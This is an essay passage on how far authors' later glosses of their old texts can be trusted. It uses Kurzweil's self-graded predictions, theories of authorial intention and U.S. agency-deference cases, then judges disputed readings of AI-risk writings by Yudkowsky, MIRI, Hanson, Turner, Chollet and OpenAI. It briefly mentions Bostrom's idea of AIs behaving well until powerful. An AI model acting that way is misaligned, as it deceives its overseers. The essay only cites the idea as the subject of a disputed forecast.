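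The close-call and bad-luck defences don't change what the forecast meant. The expert admits that she said Quebec would leave Canada and that it didn't. The timing defence is more like a reinterpretation, because it treats the date as a detail when other people thought it was part of the claim. Tetlock also lists a defence that is even more like one, in which the expert says her forecast applied only under certain conditions, which haven't yet come about. People who say that the old warnings were always about much more powerful AIs are making this defence.

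Any of these defences may be correct. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AIs might behave well until they became powerful, so his defenders can point to that condition in his book. It is more suspicious when an expert remembers the condition only after the forecast has failed. People whose forecasts came true seldom volunteer that they were lucky or nearly wrong.

### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who believes that information technology improves at a predictable exponential rate, made many predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of them. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

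Kurzweil could reread his predictions, so he didn't have to remember them, but he had to decide what they meant, and he complained that some critics had misunderstood them. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, arguing that "personal computers" shouldn't be restricted to the products we now call by that name. Shoes with a microprocessor in the sole seem a fair example, but he also included a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets, which doesn't seem to fit. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers wouldn't have keyboards, by counting cameras and music players as computers.

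Kurzweil's original wording sometimes supports his later account of it. He had written that there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye, and a critic called the prediction false. Kurzweil answered that he had said only that such displays would exist, and they did.

Kurzweil also used the timing defence. He had predicted a supercomputer of a certain speed by 2009, and IBM expected to have one running in 2012. His main example was a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, by 2029. Kurzweil said that if a computer passed only in 2033, Kapor would win the money but his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". He has a point if Kapor thought it would take centuries, but the bet was about whether it would happen by 2029.

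Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the existing scores, so he recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports that nine of them rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide about the rest. A separate group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

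Armstrong explains in a companion post that he split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each of the nine volunteers a list in random order, so that they couldn't choose the ones they liked. They made 531 assessments in total. He asked them to judge whether each statement was true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years, but not to give him the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Armstrong told them that predictions are "acts of communication", and that one counted only if somebody in 1999 could have understood and used it. He gave the example of a prophecy that two mighty towers will fall. Its meaning seems obvious after September 2001, but beforehand it could have meant almost anything.

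The difference in timing can't explain much of the gap. Kurzweil would still be at 78% if none of his 12 "essentially correct" predictions counted as correct. The way Armstrong divided the text can't explain much of it either. If splitting Kurzweil's predictions had created 25 extra statements, all of them false, 127 correct out of 172 would still be 74%. Most of the gap must come from how the graders read the words and what they knew about the technology.

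The volunteers weren't necessarily right. One reader suggested that people on LessWrong might be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself, and might not know how common some new gadgets had become. The same reader proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's arguments to see how many marks they would change, which would have been a good test. The gap between the two panels shows that outsiders also differ considerably from each other. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* used 105 statements and a new panel. This time more than half of the verdicts were strongly negative.

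### What an author knows that a grader doesn't

The students in the memory experiments misremembered a percentage or a mark on an opinion scale, but nobody asked them what they had meant by it. An author explaining an old essay can reread it, and the words may remind him what he was thinking when he wrote them. This partly answers the reviewer who thinks a recent reader knows Yudkowsky's posts better than someone relying on memory. But the author rereads the essay with his present opinions, which may affect how he interprets it, just as wearing an iPod may have affected how Kurzweil interpreted his old predictions.

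Authors also know things that readers can't get from the page, such as which arguments they cut, whom they were arguing with and what they hoped to achieve. Kurzweil may well have been picturing something like a music player when he wrote "personal computers" in the 1990s, and if he says so, he is the best witness to that. Armstrong's volunteers couldn't have known it, and Armstrong had asked them only what somebody in 1999 would have taken the sentence to mean.

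## How much weight each author's reading deserves

Kurzweil disagreed with Armstrong's volunteers partly because he was judging what he had believed, while they were judging what his sentences told a reader. An author's explanation of his own text is evidence about both, but it is much better evidence about what he believed than about what the text means.

### What literary critics say about intention

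Literary critics have argued for eighty years about how much weight an author's reading of his own work deserves. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), Wimsatt and Beardsley held that critics shouldn't judge a poem by what the poet intended. A successful poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do. If he failed, the intention isn't in the poem, and a critic who supplies it from outside is writing about the poet's life. They thought a poem "belongs to the public" because it is made of language, which also belongs to the public.

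Wimsatt and Beardsley's best example is a line in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", in which Prufrock has heard mermaids singing. John Donne had also written about hearing mermaids, so a critic could have asked Eliot, who was still alive, whether he was thinking of Donne. Wimsatt and Beardsley said that even a clear answer would have nothing to do with the poem, because critics don't settle questions "by consulting the oracle". They would ask instead whether the poem makes better sense if Prufrock has Donne in mind.

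"The Intentional Fallacy" also describes a puzzle about revision. If an author says that his second version achieves what he intended all along, then what he specifically intended the first time wasn't his intention. The same puzzle arises when an author leaves an old essay unchanged and adds a note above it saying what he meant.

However, Wimsatt and Beardsley made an exception for "practical messages", which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention. If a man leaves his neighbour a note saying "water the big one" and she waters the wrong plant, she can't defend herself by offering a richer interpretation. Most of the texts in these AI disputes are practical messages, such as forecasts, research agendas and an announcement. The burning building is a harder case because Yudkowsky made his argument with a story. But he was still trying to convince people of something, so "The Intentional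 Fallacy" supports his critics less than they might expect.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's way of sorting evidence is more useful here. They distinguish public evidence, such as the words, the grammar and the ordinary history of the language, from private evidence, such as letters and reported conversations. In between are the special meanings that an author or a small circle attaches to words. LessWrong was such a circle, so a reader may rely on what its members meant by "genie" in 2007, provided they really did use the word that way then.

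Knowing a lot about an author can also mislead a reader. Donne wrote that "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear, and a scholar who knew of his interest in astronomy took this to mean the Earth's motion around the Sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought Donne meant an earthquake, because he says that people reckon afterwards what it "did and meant", and the Earth's motion around the Sun has no afterwards. Someone who has followed Yudkowsky's recent arguments about inner alignment could easily make the same mistake by reading them into his old posts.

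Critics, like authors, gain from having their readings accepted. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, wrote that Wimsatt and Beardsley wanted critics to have a monopoly on judging poems, at a time when English literature was becoming a professional academic subject. That motive wouldn't refute their argument.

Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He thought that a text is made of things other people have already written, that its meanings come together only in the reader, and that naming an author limits what it can mean. He began with a sentence about womanhood from a Balzac story and argued that nobody could ever know whether it expressed the hero's view, Balzac's own or the common wisdom of the time.

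Barthes's argument about Balzac's sentence is good, but it helps the LessWrong reviewer who cited it against Yudkowsky's 2024 note less than it seems to. If Barthes is right, the reviewer can read the burning building as a parable about AI, but someone else can equally read it as a study of grief. A critic who argues that GPT-4 has undermined a claim Yudkowsky made in 2007 needs the essay to make that particular claim, so the critic can't rely on Barthes.

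E. D. Hirsch made the main case for the author in *Validity in Interpretation*, also in 1967. He argued that the same words can usually carry several meanings, and that unless we look for the author's meaning, nothing makes one interpretation correct and another wrong. He separated a text's meaning, which the author fixes by writing it, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to anything else and can keep changing. He also held that the words must be able to convey the author's meaning to other people, so authors can't mean whatever they like.

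Hirsch gives authority over a text's meaning to the author at the time of writing. An author who rereads the work years later and sees something new in it has found a new significance. This describes the paperclip case rather well, since Yudkowsky's 2003 message may be very relevant to inner alignment without having been about it.

Few philosophers now think an author has complete control over what a work means. In *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, Irvin (2006) asks whether a literary work means just what its author intended, and her short answer is no, because conventions limit what words can mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, moderate defenders of intention let the author choose among the meanings a work can bear. On this view, if the intended meaning isn't one of them, the work's meaning depends on convention and perhaps to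 some extent on context.

The historian Quentin Skinner asked what a writer was doing in writing a text. If a policeman tells a skater that the ice over there is thin, she can understand every word and still miss that he is warning her. Skinner looked for the answer in the arguments and conventions of the writer's time. In 2007 people were proposing to make AI safe with a simple rule, and Yudkowsky was attacking those proposals. This context supports his remark to Barnett that he was illustrating the failure of "crisp physical predicates".

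Skinner complained about historians who say that Petrarch began the Renaissance by climbing Mont Ventoux, since Petrarch can't have meant to do that. He also held that people can't have meant something they could never have been brought to accept as a correct description of their meaning. Barnett should therefore be careful about attributing to MIRI beliefs that its writers would have rejected at the time, though what they reject today is weaker evidence of what they meant then.

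The philosopher Jerrold Levinson offers a compromise called hypothetical intentionalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that a work means what the appropriate audience would most reasonably think the author intended, based on public evidence. That evidence can include the author's other work and the debates he took part in, but not private writing such as his diary.

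Suppose the audience's best guess is that a work means A, and then somebody finds a letter proving that the author meant B. Levinson has to say that the work still means A. That seems right if we want to know what the public learned from the work, but absurd if we want to know what the author thought. In *The Hypothetical Intentionalist's Dilemma*, Stecker (2010) argues that Levinson's view has straightforward counterexamples, and that Levinson fails to show how it differs from choosing whichever interpretation makes the work most valuable. The second objection applies to friendly readers of AI essays, who may choose the interpretation that makes the essay right. *Hypothetical Intentionalism*, a critical survey, finds that Levinson and others who share the label disagree so much that it would be better to speak of hypothetical intentionalisms.

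These theorists are easier to reconcile if we separate what an author believed from what the text means. Skinner and Levinson seem the best guides to the text's meaning, and an author's later explanation is one more interpretation to check against the words. Authors have first-hand knowledge of what they believed, though they may have forgotten it. When Chollet calls ARC the simplest possible test, he might be correctly reporting what he privately thought of it in 2019 and still be misdescribing the paper he published.

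### When American courts ask the author

Courts have to reach a decision even when a text is unclear. In the United States, government agencies write the detailed rules under laws passed by Congress, and judges sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own rule. Lawyers call this Auer deference, after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a case about police overtime. Under the agency's rule, salaried employees couldn't get overtime, and pay didn't count as a salary if it was "subject to" cuts based on performance. A police manual said that officers might lose pay for breaking department rules. Four appeals courts had held that such a manual alone made pay "subject to" cuts, while two had required an actual practice of docking pay.

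The Supreme Court followed the agency's reading, although the agency had first given it in a brief for that case. But the agency wasn't a party, and it wrote the brief because the Court asked for its views. The Court saw no reason to doubt that the reading was the agency's considered judgment.

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran in a dispute over disability payments, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop courts from deferring to agencies' readings of their own ambiguous rules. The justices refused by five votes to four, but they sent his case back because the lower court had deferred too quickly. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if you don't know what a memo or an email means, you would probably want to ask the person who wrote it. She added that the author is less helpful if he never thought about the problem, and less helpful still if a lot of time has passed, especially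 if he used to read the rule differently.

Only three other justices joined Kagan in that passage. Chief Justice John Roberts provided the fifth vote for the part that limits deference. Under those limits, a judge must first examine the rule's text, structure, history and purpose. If only one reasonable reading remains, the agency's opinion doesn't matter. If several remain, the agency may choose only among those.

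Even then, the reading must be the agency's official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect "fair and considered judgment", which excludes a "convenient litigating position" or an excuse for something the agency has already done. Judges cannot defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the rule. For this reason, the Supreme Court has only rarely deferred to an agency that contradicted its own earlier interpretation.

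Most of these conditions also apply to essays. One lower court refused to treat a mid-level official's speech as his department's position, and the same caution applies when a defender on LessWrong explains what Bostrom meant. Agencies also get no special authority over a rule that merely repeats Congress's words, because they didn't choose those words. Similarly, Yudkowsky has no special authority over Bostrom's paragraphs about the paperclip factory, because he didn't write them.

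The comparison overstates how much deference an essayist deserves, though. Kagan gave more weight to a different reason for deference: Congress presumably wants agencies to make policy decisions in their field. Nobody has given Yudkowsky or Chollet the power to decide what their old writing means, so the only reason left to defer to them is the weaker one, that authors often know what they had in mind.

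Kisor had warned that agencies would write vague rules so that they could pick the meaning later. Kagan replied that nobody had produced a real example, and that agencies prefer clear rules because people are more likely to comply with them. Forecasters have less reason to be clear, because nobody has to comply with a forecast and a vague one is harder to prove wrong.

Auer deference still exists, but some people want the Court to end it. In 2024 the justices abolished a similar practice, which had let agencies interpret unclear laws passed by Congress. *Stare Decisis and Administrability* (2025) examines the aftermath of *Kisor*, which produced four competing opinions, for clues about how lower courts will apply the 2024 ruling. A new case, *Beaird v. United States*, concerns the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference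 Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026) reports that Kendrick Beaird faced a higher sentencing range because his handgun had a 17-round magazine. He says the commentary improperly expanded the guideline.

The government wants judges to keep deferring to the commentary, but in its *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (2026), the Department of Justice accepts *Kisor*'s limits and says the lower court was wrong to let commentary override a guideline whose text is clear. In its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the justices to overrule both *Auer* and *Kisor*. The Court heard the case on 13 October 2026, and Bantz (2026), in *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, reports that the justices appeared sceptical of ending deference to the commentary. Buehler (2026), in *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*,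 reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that deferring would blow a "pretty big hole" in the 2024 ruling, but his colleagues seemed less troubled.

American judges are harsher on legislators who explain a law after passing it. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), a case about suing vaccine makers, Justice Antonin Scalia refused to rely on a report that a congressional committee wrote the year after the law passed. He called legislative history from after a law's enactment "a contradiction in terms". Members of Congress couldn't have considered the report when they voted, because it hadn't been written yet.

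OpenAI had several founders, and Musk can speak only for himself when he testifies about what "open" stood for. His testimony resembles a legislator's later remark about a law, since no member of Congress can say what the hundreds of others meant.

### Five questions to ask of a gloss

The courts' rules and the memory experiments suggest asking whether an author who explains an old text stated the same reading before the awkward evidence appeared. If he did, he can't have invented it to escape that evidence, and it can't be a product of hindsight. The earlier statement should make the same claim, though, not just use some of the same words.

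A reader should first check whether the original wording allows the author's later reading, just as a judge checks a rule's wording before considering an agency's interpretation of it. If the wording rules the reading out, the author may have meant it privately but didn't publish it. This is a low standard, because wording can allow a reading without favouring it. For example, "nobody will look after this garden properly" could be a claim about laziness, but it could equally be a claim about ignorance.

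It also helps to know how readers understood the text when it appeared, and whether the author corrected them. An author who saw a misreading and could easily have corrected it, but didn't, may have found it close enough. Silence means less if the author never saw the comment or had too many to answer.

Instead of the courts' rule about convenient litigating positions, we ask whether a reading helps or hurts the author who gives it. A helpful reading may well be true, because sensible people often did mean something sensible. But the author has an extra reason to give a helpful reading, so the author's word is weaker evidence for it.

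The last question is what the reading would rule out. Once the earlier questions have addressed whether the author meant it, this one helps judge how much the claim is worth if he did. An author may truthfully report that he always meant something no experience could contradict. He would not have changed his claim after the fact, but his old text would be of little use to anyone deciding what to do.

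### What an author's word is worth in numbers

Take the woman who wrote that no gardener would ever look after her garden properly. She now says she meant that he would be lazy, and the buyer thinks it equally likely that she meant he would be ignorant. If she did mean laziness, she would almost certainly say so, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. If she meant ignorance, she might still say laziness, because she has forgotten or doesn't want to look foolish. Call that 0.6. After hearing her, the buyer should believe her with probability

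0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%.

So her word raises his confidence only from 50% to 61%, because he would probably have heard the same thing either way.

Now suppose she says, "I did mean that he'd never learn what the plants need, and I was wrong." She might say this with probability 0.9 if she did mean it, and 0.1 if she didn't, since she would then have little reason to say it. The buyer's belief that she meant it should rise from 50% to 90%.

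The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the probability that she would give this account if it were false. If that probability is 0.8, the buyer ends up only 54% confident in her account, compared with 76% if it is 0.3. A probability of 0.3 might suit a remark she made at dinner before any gardener had been hired, when she had nothing to defend.

If the rest of the letter leaves only a 20% chance that she meant laziness, her convenient explanation raises it to 28%, while an admission against her interest could raise it to 69%. A friend who backs up the convenient explanation would raise the buyer's estimate from 61% to 71% if he were an independent witness, but much less if he has discussed it with her for years. Bensinger had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for a decade when he vouched for them.

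### The eight cases compared

The foom debate gets two rows in the table because Yudkowsky and Hanson each explained their own side of it.

| Later reading | Stated before the awkward evidence? | Does the wording allow it? | Readers at the time, and any correction | Helps or hurts the author? | What would count against it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: the 2007 wish essay wasn't about AIs failing to understand us | Yes, by 2011 | Yes | Most thought it was about AI but split over understanding; he went along with the AI reading | Helps | A short program that captures human values | Clarifies, but leaves out how hard wishes are to specify |
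| MIRI: it was always about preferences, not predictions | On understanding, yes; on "always", no | Only in part | Loosemore took it as "knows but doesn't care"; Hibbard argued about the learned goal, and Yudkowsky answered him | Helps | Very little that a chatbot could say | Right about understanding, wrong about specification |
| Defenders: the warnings covered only much stronger AIs | For Bostrom, yes | Yes for Bostrom, doubtful for Yudkowsky, no for the robot post | In 2016 most commenters granted Christiano a weak aligned AI | Helps | Little, until the danger arrives | Clarifies Bostrom only |
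| Yudkowsky: paperclips illustrated inner alignment | Yes, by 2018, but no such message from 2003 has turned up | It doesn't exclude it or suggest it | Many learned the factory version from Bostrom; Yudkowsky objected in 2018 and 2022 | Helps | A superintelligence that reliably adopts the goal its trainers chose | General lesson clarifies; inner alignment is an addition |
| Yudkowsky: self-improvement was always for later | Yes, in 2008 | Yes, but it is vague about when | Hanson pressed him on speed, and he answered | Helps | Little, if life stays normal until the end | Clarifies the order, narrows the claim |
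| Hanson: foom needs one big, broad, secret advance | Yes, in 2008 | Yes | Yudkowsky's 2017 summary partly matches it | Helps | One small project suddenly overtaking the world | Mostly clarifies; narrows his view of how humans arose |
| Turner: his paper wrongly treated reward as the goal | He says he changed his mind | Yes, anyone can check the definitions | Some used it to support fears about real AIs; he added disclaimers | Mostly hurts | Trained AIs that generally pursue reward | Openly changes his mind |
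| Chollet: ARC was only the most basic test | Caveats in 2019; "simplest" only after o3 | Yes on AGI, no on "simplest" | Patel welcomed a fixed standard; Chollet denied in 2024 that it was an acid test | Helps | No score on the first ARC test could | Clarifies on AGI; changes the claim about fluid intelligence |
| OpenAI: "open" meant shared benefits | Yes, in private emails | The announcement does, Altman's interview doesn't | Reporters expected public research; Brockman drafted a correction in 2016 | Helps, in court | OpenAI keeping the benefits to itself | Right about the emails, not about what the public heard |

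Altman's line about the "greatest threat" isn't in the table because he has never offered a new reading of it.

Each author in the table can point to something older that supports at least part of his reading. The usual mistake is to claim too much for that evidence, as when Yudkowsky says that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences, or when Chollet calls his test the simplest one possible. An old statement can prove that an author held a view, but not that he never wrote anything else. Critics make the same mistake when they treat one damaging sentence as an author's whole position, as Barnett came close to doing with the remark about "understanding a sentence in English".

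Most of the readings also benefit the people who give them, so their word alone deserves something like the seller's 61%. The rest of the evidence has to come from the old texts, which differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. Turner's theorem has definitions that anyone can look up, and OpenAI's emails have dates. Yudkowsky's parable has neither definitions nor a dated forecast, which is one reason people still argue about it.

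A reading's weight also depends on who offers it. A defender, rather than Bostrom himself, made the claim about the treacherous turn, so it has no author's authority, but it holds up because the 2014 book contains the condition. Shah is discussing his own post on the household robot, and he admits that he used to think the problem was to write a utility function. There is little reason to doubt him, since the admission goes against his interest and matches what he published.

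Hanson's and Yudkowsky's readings of the foom debate fit the history about equally well, but Hanson's is easier to disprove. If one small project suddenly overtook the rest of the world, everyone would know Hanson was wrong, whereas years of ordinary economic growth wouldn't count against Yudkowsky. This difference is no reason to doubt that Yudkowsky believed his view in 2008.

The verdict on MIRI is the easiest to dispute. Yudkowsky can argue that, for the kind of machine MIRI's writers had in mind, anything they wrote about specifying values was also about preferences. This is a fair defence of his own fable about the wrong utility function, but it works less well for Soares, who in 2017 treated learning what people value as a separate task.

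Chollet could dispute his verdict by saying that his 2019 conjecture was about a human-level solver, which o3 wasn't. But he would first have to withdraw his later remark about what passing the test shows.

If someone finds the message that Yudkowsky remembers, the verdict on the paperclip example could change, because inner alignment would no longer look like a later addition.

Turner's case is the clearest, although 90% may be too much weight to give his reading. He had a newer theory to promote, and calling the old paper a mistake helped him promote it. If there was a 30% chance he would have said so even if the paper hadn't made that mistake, his reading deserves a weight of 75%.

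People may disagree about OpenAI because they care about different readers. The 2016 email is excellent evidence for a jury deciding what Musk understood, but it is no evidence of what a programmer learned from Altman's interview.
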